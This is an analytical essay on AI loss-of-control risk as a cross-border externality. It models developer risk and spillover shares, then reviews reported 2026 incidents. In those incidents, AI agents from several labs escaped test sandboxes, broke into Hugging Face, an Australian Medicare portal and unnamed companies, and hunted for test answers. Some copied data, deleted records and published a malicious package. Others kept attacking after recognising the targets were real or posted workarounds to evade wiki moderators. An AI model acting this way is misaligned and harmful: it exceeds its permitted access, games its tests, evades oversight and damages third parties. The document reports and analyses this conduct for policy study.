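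The claim that the least careful developer sets the risk for everyone is more plausible if it covers only developers able to build a dangerous system. At first, that may be only the most capable developer, and the danger depends on how careful that developer is. As others catch up, the least careful of them can become the main source of risk.

There are two further possibilities, and in both of them a well-aligned system can make up for a careless developer elsewhere. One is that the first developer to build a sufficiently powerful system decides the outcome for everyone, because it either causes a catastrophe or gains enough of a lead to prevent others from causing one. Suppose that the careful developer has a 60% chance of arriving first, the average one 30% and the careless one 10%. We then weight each developer's risk by its chance of arriving first:

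0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 4.1%

The careless developer would still contribute almost half of this risk, but a one-point improvement by the careful developer would reduce it six times as much as the same improvement by the careless one. These odds are held fixed here, but in a real race developers may cut corners to arrive sooner.

Alternatively, one aligned system might protect everyone even if misaligned systems also exist, which would make safety a best-shot good. The world would then suffer only if all three developers failed. If failures were independent, the probability of that would be 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.20, or one in ten thousand. If failures shared a cause, it would be 1%, the same as the careful developer's own risk. Both figures hold only if an aligned system could defend people against misaligned ones.

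The next table compares these cases for the same three developers. In the case where only the most capable developer matters, that developer is assumed to be the careful one.

| What decides the outcome | Total risk | Fall if the careless developer cuts one point | Fall if the careful developer cuts one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure, independent | 24.8% | 0.94 points | 0.76 points |
| Any failure, shared cause | 20% | 1 point | 0 |
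| Most capable developer | 1% | 0 | 1 point |
| First to arrive | 4.1% | 0.1 points | 0.6 points |
| One aligned system protects all, independent | 0.01% | 0.0005 points | 0.01 points |

The last three cases are optimistic in that the careless developer is harmless, usually because it is too late or others can defend against it. The first-to-arrive case in particular requires a decisive lead. The Singapore Consensus estimates that downloadable models are at most about a year behind, so the leader would have to secure the outcome quickly. Otherwise several developers would soon have dangerous systems, and a failure by any one of them might be enough to cause a loss of control.

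### Choosing not to build

In his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes five kinds of global public good. Three correspond to the usual best-shot, weakest-link and summation rules. The other two are coordination, such as agreeing on common technical standards, and mutual restraint, such as refraining from nuclear tests.

If no developer knows how to make a very powerful system safe, the relevant kind of public good is mutual restraint, which means that nobody builds one. When failures are independent, each developer that stays out reduces the danger. If a fourth developer joined the three in our example and was as careful as the best of them, the total risk would rise from 24.8% to 25.5%. If the failures had a shared cause, the total risk would stay at 20%.

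Restraint resembles a weakest-link good in that one state can spoil it for the rest, but the incentives are different. A resident of Anarchia who builds a low wall saves money but gets flooded along with the neighbours. A state that secretly builds a powerful AI system may gain a military or commercial advantage over those that held back, so it can have a reason to defect even when it believes everyone else will comply. Alignment techniques would not solve this problem. States would need some way to check that others were not building such systems, and to make building them unattractive.

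Restraint also means giving up a great deal. Dung and Mai give the example of a rule limiting developers to systems no more capable than those of 2010. Such systems couldn't cause a catastrophe, but so many people would want better ones that the rule would be unlikely to hold. A limit on only the most dangerous systems would require states to give up less, but they would have to agree on which systems count as dangerous enough to restrict.

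### Research and implementation

As we saw earlier, discovering an alignment technique and using it follow different rules, and the three developers show how much the benefit depends on who adopts it. Suppose a technique halves the risk of any developer who adopts it. If the developers' failures are independent, adoption by all three cuts the total risk from 24.8% to 12.7%, but adoption by only the careful and average developers cuts it to just 22.4%. If the failures have a shared cause, adoption by all three cuts the risk from 20% to 10%, but adoption by only the careful and average developers leaves it at 20%.

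Implementation is therefore close to a weakest-link task, at least among developers with dangerous systems and as long as no one can protect the rest. It requires skilled people, computing power, and a willingness to accept the safety tax. If a technique slows a developer's system or delays its release, the developer bears that loss in addition to the price of the information.

Research is close to best-shot, but not perfectly so, because a technique that fails more often than the best one can still be worth discovering if it works where the best one fails. Dung and Mai's calculation suggests that ten mediocre techniques that fail in different conditions can far outperform one good technique. Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some methods in reserve for situations such as systems beginning to resist shutdown.

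To help another developer, a discovery must also fit the system that developer is building. Training on human ratings fits easily into the way companies now make their models. Some alternatives would require a company to change how its model acquires abilities. One is Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of their own. Dung and Mai think it might be possible to combine Scientist AI with current methods, but say that researchers would need to find out. If the two can't be combined, Scientist AI could be a breakthrough for the developer that adopts it but of little use to a competitor whose models work differently.

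### When anyone can run the model

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model without its developer's supervision or safeguards, so the weakest link may be a user the developer doesn't know about.

A tiny risk per user can add up to a substantial one when there are many users. If 10,000 people each had a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and their failures were independent, the total risk would be about 9.5%. But people running the same model share its flaws, so their failures would probably be far from independent. They differ in how carefully they use it. This is closer to the shared-cause case, where the total risk depends on the least careful person. In a group of thousands, some will be very careless, and a few may remove the safeguards on purpose.

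Faisal reports that four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs in Gray Swan's tests. These rates were well above those of the leading closed models but below those of Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose weights are also closed. But testing an open-weight model as released can't show how it will behave after other people modify it.

With closed models, more of the risk is concentrated at the developer. Anthropic, which does not release its weights, judged catastrophic harm less likely from outside use of its models than from its own internal use. It can monitor both kinds of use and withdraw a model that goes wrong. The developer of an open-weight model can stop distributing it but can't recall the copies. Restraint by other developers would not help much, because one release of a sufficiently capable model, or one theft of a closed model's weights, would be enough to give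 careless users access to such a model.

The lag between closed and open-weight models offers some protection. If dangerous abilities appear first in a closed system, its developer may have several months to notice them and warn others before a comparable model becomes freely available. This works only if the developer recognises the danger and reports it, and if the others decide not to release their own models. Running the most capable models also takes expensive hardware, so there are far fewer potential weak links than people who can download a model.

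Open weights make it harder to help the weakest link. A company can give an alignment technique to a rival developer, who can build it into a model before release. But if a user later removes it, the company that supplied the technique has no one to negotiate with.

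## Would the harm cross borders or stay in the state that built the system?

So far we have assumed that a catastrophic loss of control would harm everyone, wherever it began. But the harm might fall mainly on the country whose developers caused it. That country would then have good reason to be careful for its own sake, and other governments would have less reason to worry about its carelessness.

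### The spillover share

The spillover share of a failure is the fraction of its harm that falls outside the state that built the system. If a failure costs the world $100 billion and $30 billion of that falls on other countries, the share is 30%.

Suppose a failure would cost the world $10 trillion and has an 8% chance of happening. Each $8 billion the builder's government spends on safety halves the remaining chance. The first halving, from 8% to 4%, saves the world $400 billion on average. Later ones save less, and going from 0.125% to 0.0625% would save only $6.25 billion, so a government that counted everyone's losses would stop at 0.125%. A government that counts only its own country's losses stops when the next halving would save less than $8 billion at home.

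| Spillover share | Harm at home | Harm abroad | Chance of failure the builder accepts | Average loss abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9 trillion | $1 trillion | 0.125% | $1.25 billion |
| 50% | $5 trillion | $5 trillion | 0.25% | $12.5 billion |
| 90% | $1 trillion | $9 trillion | 1% | $90 billion |
| 99% | $0.1 trillion | $9.9 trillion | 8% | $792 billion |

If 90% of the harm stays at home, the builder takes every precaution that the world as a whole would want. If only 10% stays at home, it accepts eight times as much risk. At 1%, it takes no precautions, although the first $8 billion spent on them would have saved the world $400 billion. As the share of the harm that falls abroad rises, foreigners lose more, both because they bear more of the harm and because the builder takes less care. When that share rises from 10% to 90%, the harm abroad if control is lost grows ninefold,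 but the average loss abroad grows 72-fold because the risk is also eight times as high.

The builder in this example is a government that can regulate its developers. A company may be careless even when the spillover share is zero, because it can't lose more than it is worth and other people in the country bear the rest of the damage. The government can deal with that through its own laws, but it has much less reason to protect people in other countries, who don't vote in its elections or pay its taxes.

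The share of harm that falls abroad also depends on the size of the country that built the system. If a failure harmed everyone on Earth equally, about 96% of the harm from an American system would fall abroad, compared with about 83% for a Chinese system and more than 99% for a British one. If the harm were proportional to wealth instead of population, the American figure would be closer to three-quarters.

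### When everyone dies

If an American system caused human extinction, the spillover share would be about 96%, since that much of the harm would fall on people in other countries. But every American would die too, so a high spillover share doesn't mean that the country that built the system has little at stake. With the halving costs above, a government that cared only about Americans would stop reducing the risk four or five halvings earlier than one that cared about everybody, leaving the risk about 25 times as high. Both levels might still be extremely low, because a government would pay a great deal to keep its whole population alive.

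Extinction is an odd case for the theory of externalities because it would kill the builder too. Even a selfish builder would be very careful if it understood the danger. But it may not understand the danger, or may expect to gain enough to justify the risk. A government that puts the chance of extinction at one in a million will spend little on preventing it, even if the true chance is one in ten.

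In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that leaders could knowingly accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was to fall behind a rival. The paper cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and contrasts this attitude with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

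Suppose a state accepts a 10% chance of extinction for a 90% chance of dominating the world. People elsewhere face the same 10% chance of dying, but the best they can hope for is to live under another state's dominance. They have a complaint because nobody asked them whether to take the risk, even though the builder is risking its own citizens too.

### Degrees of loss of control

Most imagined failures are less extreme. At Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works for *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of their economic cost. The researchers compared these by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They arrived at three categories:

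- Deviation causes limited harm and is easy to stop. In one real case, an AI coding system wiped a company's database after people had told it not to change anything. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion of damage, based on a threshold from a US government risk assessment.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, but people can eventually contain it, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here, including engineered pandemics, a war and the disruption of critical infrastructure.
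- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. The other four scenarios belong here, and all of them end in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as a true loss of control. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They note that some experts find even extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026, before that summer's incidents, they judged that existing systems could not cause such a loss of control.

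Most of the literature sets its scenarios in the United States, and Stix and colleagues assumed an American location where a scenario gave none, so that they could compare costs. We can't tell from those estimates what share of the harm would fall abroad. Stix and colleagues also used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, which hides a difference that could matter to other countries. A one-day collapse of a national power grid might be severe but end before it did much damage abroad. A system that quietly copied itself for a year might do little harm at first but would have plenty of time to spread.

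*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) grades warning signs on another scale, from 0 to 5. The lower levels depend mostly on how often researchers and users observe behaviour such as deception or resistance to shutdown. Corrective measures stop working only at level 5, leaving few ways to contain the harm. This loss of containment probably matters more to other countries than the number of earlier warnings.

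### How harm could travel

The harm would probably spread least across borders if people lost control of AI inside one state's ministries, armed forces or industry. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how companies and armies could hand over one task after another, each time for a sensible reason, until people no longer had the skills to take the work back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an organisation with the legal authority and physical access to stop a system can still find it very hard to do so if it has no other way to provide an essential service. Most of the victims would be that state's own citizens. Trade, finance and military alliances could carry some of the harm abroad if, for example, a failure closed a major port. But Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a connection between two systems doesn't prove that a failure will spread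 from one to the other. Spare equipment and alternative suppliers can contain the damage.

Harm can also cross borders when a model is exported. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, most of the patients it harms will be in Southeast Asia. A fault in a widely exported model could therefore have a high spillover share even if no system escaped. The same would be true if foreign governments relied on that model to run public services.

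A system with an internet connection could also attack computers abroad to obtain money, information or computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a runaway system might copy North Korea, which has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. Distance offers little protection, because an attacker can reach a badly maintained computer on another continent as easily as one next door. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) estimates that it caused more than $10 billion in damage. How far an attack spreads depends on how well the owners of foreign networks have protected them and how quickly they can disconnect affected machines.

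Copies of an AI system running on foreign computers might do no immediate damage, but they would prevent the builder from ending the failure alone. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that switching off a model works well when it runs on known equipment. But if several copies can operate independently, stopping one leaves the others running, and the builder's government has no authority over a data centre in another country. Bengio and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which a model copied to new servers the code and weights that researchers had presented as its own. They also report that models could not yet reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. A copy of one of the most capable models would probably also have to run in a big data centre, where a foreign government that found it could shut it down.

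A contagious pathogen could carry the harm much further and would keep spreading even after people shut down the system that made it. In a scenario from Hendrycks and colleagues, a runaway AI system takes over household and factory robots and uses them to make and release biological weapons. That would require far more agile robots than companies had when the scenario was written. The Federation of American Scientists says that laboratory skills and access to materials also remain serious barriers. Many dangerous substances also don't spread from person to person. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 when it released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but the poisoning didn't keep spreading because a gas cannot reproduce.

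A military malfunction could kill foreigners even if the AI system never left its own base. The Federation of American Scientists warns that an opponent could mistake the malfunction for a deliberate attack, or that a faulty system could report an attack that wasn't happening. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that his country's satellites had raised a false alarm. Faster AI systems may leave less time for such judgement. If the crisis led to war, the harm would fall mainly on the two sides and their allies. Stix and colleagues think even mutual bombing would in most cases remain limited to one region, but a large nuclear war could cause hunger worldwide. The spillover share would therefore depend heavily on how the other side responded to the malfunction.

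The most extreme possibility is that an AI system gains decisive power over governments. Hendrycks and colleagues think this could happen if AI systems took over AI research entirely. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher working around the clock, each 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this only sped up progress tenfold, a decade of research would take a year. They expect that developers who pursued this kind of automation at full speed would probably lose control.

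A system that could defeat every government would not be contained by national borders. But one with a smaller advantage might take over only the state where it was running. Other countries would then face a dangerous foreign power, as they have before, and the threat to them would depend on that state's weapons and economy. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that even if a disaster is worldwide, the claim that it would cause extinction needs a separate argument. People live far apart and in very different conditions, so anyone who predicts extinction must explain why none of them would survive.

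### The case for global harm

Hendrycks and colleagues write that if one state loses control of its AI, "it jeopardizes the security of all states". One reason to believe them is that an AI system could pursue almost any aim more effectively with more money, more computing power and less interference from people. Much of the money and computing power is in other states, whose governments might also try to shut the system down. A system that had overcome its developers could therefore come into conflict with those states, even if its original aim had nothing to do with them.

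Harm could also spread through the economy, because the countries that build the most capable AI systems have some of the world's largest economies. A researcher with ties to OpenAI and Harvard remarks in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that a catastrophe for the United States would probably affect people worldwide. In the 2008 financial crisis, losses on American mortgages led to recessions in other countries. Tran argues that no state could deal with a catastrophic AI failure alone. Neighbours might then have to provide aid or take in refugees, even if the failure stayed within one country.

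Still, the claim that all states would be in danger is too broad. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways to lose control: growing dependence on AI, someone deliberately releasing a dangerous system, and runaway AI research. Their claim is convincing for runaway research and for the release of a very capable system. It is harder to see why dependence in one state would make people elsewhere lose control of their own institutions. The best answer is that if one army or industry becomes faster by handing decisions to AI, its competitors may feel they have to do the same. Every state could then lose control of its own systems, but these would be separate failures with a common cause. Each government could still keep people in charge and accept the disadvantage.

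### The case for local harm

The case for local harm begins with where an AI system has access and trust. Bengio and colleagues list three features of a system's surroundings that affect the risk:

- how critical the processes it deals with are;
- what it can reach, such as the internet or cloud computing;
- what it has permission to do.

All three are likely to be greatest in the builder's own country. A government might let a domestic system help run its power grid or plan its military operations, but it would be very unlikely to give a rival's system the same role. Anthropic's view that its internal use of its models is riskier than outside use is some evidence for this.

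A runaway system would first have to deceive or disable the developers and security staff who can correct it or switch it off, and they are also in the state that built it. Many attempts would presumably fail at this stage, with some harm to the company and none to foreigners. If a fault did reach a hospital or a factory, the builder's government could order the operators to disconnect the system without waiting for another country to agree.

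The kind of misbehaviour seen in current models strengthens this argument. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, by an OpenAI and Harvard researcher, calls it "bounded misalignment". A model may cheat on a task or break rules to finish it, but it generally doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated plan. If this remains true of more capable systems, most of the damage should occur close to the work people give them. A system in charge of a port might wreck the port, but it would have no plan to take over a foreign government. The researcher accepts that secret plans could emerge as capabilities grow.

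An important exception is that states give some AI systems work directed at foreigners. A system that an army has trained to break into enemy networks would have its access and permissions abroad, so a failure close to its task would occur in another country.

The local argument also relies too much on the order of events. A system may harm its overseers first and still do most of its harm to others. The overseers know the system best and have the most direct means of stopping it. If they fail, foreign governments would have to deal with it knowing less and without access to the original machines. Being able to shut off limited failures at home is also only partly reassuring, since some failures stay limited because someone can shut them off.

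### A reactor accident and a pathogen leak

A reactor accident is a good example of harm that stays mostly near its source. A damaged reactor contains a fixed amount of radioactive material, which becomes less concentrated as it spreads and decays. The wind carried fallout from Chernobyl across much of Europe in 1986, but the worst contamination was in the region around the plant. Tran classes nuclear accidents as long-lasting but relatively simple risks, because it is fairly clear who and what they have harmed. This clarity has helped insurers and governments prepare for them, and states have agreed conventions on who must pay.

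The spillover share of a reactor accident depends on where the borders are. The land evacuated around Chernobyl in 1986 was all in the Soviet Union, but it now lies in both Ukraine and Belarus. The same accident today would have a much higher spillover share, even with identical fallout.

A leaked pathogen, unlike fallout, multiplies. One infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic, and the country where it began might suffer less than others with older populations or weaker hospitals. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the COVID-19 pandemic cost the world economy more than $10 trillion, a thousand times its figure for the NotPetya malware. It offers both as analogies for a rapid loss of control, and adds that an intelligent adversary might do far more damage than either. But both are famous because they spread so widely, and most malware never causes billions in damage,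 just as most laboratory accidents don't start an epidemic. The two cases show how far harm can travel once it multiplies, but not how often this would happen with AI.

An AI system that can act only through the equipment its owner has connected to it is more like the reactor, because it can do no further damage once people disconnect that equipment. A system that can copy itself, find its own computing power and avoid detection is more like the pathogen. However, a large AI model can run in relatively few places, while a pathogen can find a host almost anywhere people live. That difference will shrink if developers make dangerous models small enough to run on ordinary computers.

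### Severity and evidence

Spillover probably rises with severity, because the abilities that would let a failure grow very large would also help it cross borders. A system that can copy itself and resist shutdown, for example, is harder to contain within one country. Human extinction would by definition affect every country. Among less severe harms there are exceptions. The collapse of one country's power grid could be severe but mostly domestic, while a faulty chatbot sold in fifty countries could do minor harm, mostly to people outside the country that built it.

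The next table uses invented figures for the failures that one state's developers might cause over ten years. The average harm is the expected number of failures multiplied by the harm from each.

| Type of failure | Expected number | Harm from each | Spillover share | Average harm at home | Average harm abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 20 | $1 billion | 10% | $18 billion | $2 billion |
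| Serious | 0.1 | $500 billion | 40% | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| Catastrophic | 0.005 | $50 trillion | 90% | $25 billion | $225 billion |

Other states bear 77% of the average harm. Catastrophic failures account for about nine-tenths of that share, yet the chance of such a failure is only about one in 200. If the chance were one in 20,000, the average harm abroad would fall from $247 billion to about $24 billion, and two-thirds of all the harm would stay in the state that built the system.

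Nobody knows which of these chances is closer to the truth. People have seen many deviations and can study them, but bounded loss of control, as Stix and colleagues define it, still existed only in scenarios when they wrote. The case for strict loss of control depends on a long chain of steps, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step doesn't establish the rest. The claim that everyone shares the harm is therefore strongest for the failures with the least evidence. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. In the table, a 0.5% chance is enough to make a rival's carelessness mainly a danger to other countries. But a government that believes the chance is closer to one in 20,000 could reasonably conclude that a careless rival mainly endangers itself.

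## Who was harmed when AI systems escaped their developers' control in 2026?

In 2026, AI systems built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' computers. These incidents would probably count as deviations, the mildest category on the severity scale that Stix and colleagues use. But they had victims, so they offer some evidence about whether the harm from a runaway system falls on its developer, on other people in the same country or on people abroad.

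### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and the other was an unreleased research model. OpenAI had turned off some of their safeguards to see their full abilities, and it relied on a sealed test environment to keep them off the internet. According to the technical report OpenAI later published, those controls failed on 8 July.

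Copies of the models, working as agents, searched for the answers to the test and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into some of the machines behind the company's live service. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. The unreleased model was responsible for most of the intrusion.

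Hugging Face detected the attack with its own monitoring, which uses AI to pick out real threats from routine alerts. It announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), saying that it had found no tampering with its public models and datasets and didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert drew OpenAI's attention to strange activity in its own research systems. On 20 July its investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials, realised that OpenAI's agents were probably the attackers, and told Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had contained the attack, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

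OpenAI discovered the harm to Hugging Face while investigating harm to itself. Its agents had been attacking its internal systems for weeks, and on 4 July they overloaded one service until it stopped working. OpenAI had an earlier warning on 27 June, when staff traced suspicious network activity to a run of the same test and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Developers have more reason and more means to watch their own systems than other people's, which suggests that they will often be late to notice damage to outsiders.

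Both companies paid for the clean-up. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. OpenAI also had to rebuild a cluster. The company blocked the test, shut down the family of research models by 23 July, and two days later stopped all training of the model that had led the attack. Neither company has said how much it lost.

Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what had happened. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The company then investigated the American accident with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines. Open Forum's *Running amok* reports that Hugging Face at first suspected a deliberate attack by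 another AI laboratory, presumably a Chinese one. Hugging Face's chief executive mentioned only a "frontier lab" when he joked publicly about the suspicion, so the reference to China may be the writer's inference. Even so, the company spent several days not knowing that the attack was an accident, and the Federation of American Scientists fears this kind of confusion in a military crisis.

It isn't clear whether this harm crossed a border. Hugging Face is headquartered in New York but has French founders and an office in Paris. Neither company says where the compromised machines were or whose private data the agents read. The agents also misused a customer's program running on the cloud service Modal and an account at an organisation that OpenAI does not name. OpenAI says it saw no evidence of broader impact on the providers it had notified, according to HCAMag's *OpenAI discloses more victims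 in rogue agent cyber incident*.

### A government portal in Australia and a wiki in Germany

In the clearest case of harm abroad, about three weeks before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI agent took non-public data from the Australian government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or credentials, or had deleted anything.

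OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and test runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed it until the following afternoon. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "unacceptable" and criticised the delay. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to AAP's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

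Albanese later described the privacy harm as minor. Australian taxpayers also paid for their government to investigate the breach, secure the portal and review its procedures. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), drawing on the Guardian and Reuters, reports that the agent had also accessed three other systems and that OpenAI will face no criminal penalties. The government plans legislation in 2027 and a regulator that could impose significant penalties. It will also consider making it an offence for developers not to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

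Penalties like these are a standard remedy for an externality, because they make the developer pay for the harm. But Australia would have to enforce them against companies with most of their staff and assets in the United States. The AI researcher Toby Walsh also doubts that fines would work, because it is almost impossible to fine such rich companies enough. He would make the people in charge criminally liable.

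Another group of OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a German wiki, as a message board. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running list of such incidents, writes that the agents were supposed to be doing online research but exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find, according to Fortune (2026). The activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers who uncovered the episode took this as a sign that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down. The known harm was mostly the loss of the moderators' time.

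The harm fell where the agents found useful information and weak security. Services Australia had data on medical spending, and DseWiki had pages that the agents could edit. Nothing suggests that the agents chose these victims for being foreign. The argument for local harm depends on the access and trust a system has at home, but neither the Australian government nor the wiki had given these agents any special access.

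### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three break-ins, and the company disclosed a fourth in September. All four happened during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

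- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real and carried on. The July report mentioned stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. In its September assessment, Anthropic added that the model had deleted records.
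- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry from which programmers around the world install software. PyPI removed it within about an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies checking new packages for malware. One exposed its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.
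- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The first three break-ins occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic initially reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The rate is low, but developers carry out enormous numbers of runs. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. When it published the July report, it had reached two of the three organisations affected, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A spokesperson declined to identify the companies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so we don't know which countries they were in.

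Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems during a test (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Meta did not name the company. The OECD's AI-generated summaries of the incident conflict on the damage. The one in *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) describes changes to the victim's systems, while the one in *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports no damage. Meta promised a full account of the incident, according to Fortune (2026).

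Google confirmed in September that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies in May. The model guessed passwords in one case and used publicly available credentials in the other two. According to a news report quoted by Willison, it stopped each time it worked out that the company was real. Google had known about the break-ins since July but saw no need to disclose them, because the model had stopped and, in Google's view, had not harmed the companies. Google confirmed the break-ins only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

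One testing company, Irregular, was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases and in a separate incident in which an OpenAI model attacked a real website. A shared contractor is a more ordinary common cause than a shared flaw in the developers' alignment techniques. Irregular's involvement suggests that one contractor can be a weak link for several developers at once, even if each is careful with its own systems.

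The table lists the main incidents. "Unknown" means that the developer has not identified the victim.

| Developer | Victim | Did the harm cross a border? | Lasting damage | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | Unclear | Private code and data copied | Hugging Face removed the agents; OpenAI shut down the models |
| OpenAI | Services Australia | Yes, to Australia | None found | Not reported; OpenAI found it weeks later |
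| OpenAI | DseWiki | Yes, to Germany | None reported | Apparently OpenAI stopped the agents |
| Anthropic (Opus 4.6) | Unnamed third parties | Unknown | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic (Opus 4.7) | Unnamed company | Unknown | Data copied, records deleted | The model did not stop by itself |
| Anthropic (Mythos 5) | Unnamed security company | Unknown | Credentials taken | The session timed out |
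| Anthropic (research model) | Unnamed company | Unknown | None reported | The model stopped |
| Meta | Unnamed company | Unknown | Accounts differ | Not reported |
| Google | Three unnamed companies | Unknown | None, according to Google | The model stopped |

People outside the developer bore some of the harm in every case. The harm clearly crossed a border in only two cases, but the true number could be much higher because six of the other seven involve victims whose countries are unknown. At least one other victim was the developer's own government. The New York Times, quoted by Willison, reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form. Officials did not process them.

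We can't calculate a spillover share from these incidents, because we would need to know each victim's costs as well as its location. The developers are also all American, and a Chinese system might attack a different mix of victims, particularly if it found its information on Chinese websites.

### Containment or alignment?

Some security specialists saw the break-ins as failures of containment. In their view, the models did what hacking tests require, and the mistake was letting them reach real targets. McKerchar made this argument about the Hugging Face breach in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* and drew the same lessons from Anthropic's cases. Anthropic largely agreed in July, when it said its models had arguably been reasonable to believe they were in a simulation. If this is the whole explanation, a careless developer needs better security around its tests more than alignment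 techniques.

The view fits some cases better than others. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) points out that configuration errors gave the Meta and Anthropic models internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents found their own way out. OpenAI had asked the agent in the Australian breach only to do research, so that breach didn't happen during a hacking test.

Anthropic changed its mind after further study of the Mythos 5 incident. Its researchers showed other copies of the model each piece of the incident's evidence separately, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers then re-ran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged this more often but was no less likely to go ahead. It abandoned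 its planned upload of the package only when told unmistakably that the machine was live, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of those re-runs.

Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and it called both faults misalignment. But it believed that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. According to TechSpot, the company admitted to a "failure of operational security" and acknowledged that its models are not "perfectly aligned".

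These explanations are compatible, because the open connection made the harm possible and the model's behaviour affected how much harm followed. In Irregular's tests, Google's model stopped after identifying its targets as real, while Opus 4.7 went on to delete a real company's records. The tests were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison. A model may also stop once by chance. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the incident involving its research model, the model usually continued the attack.

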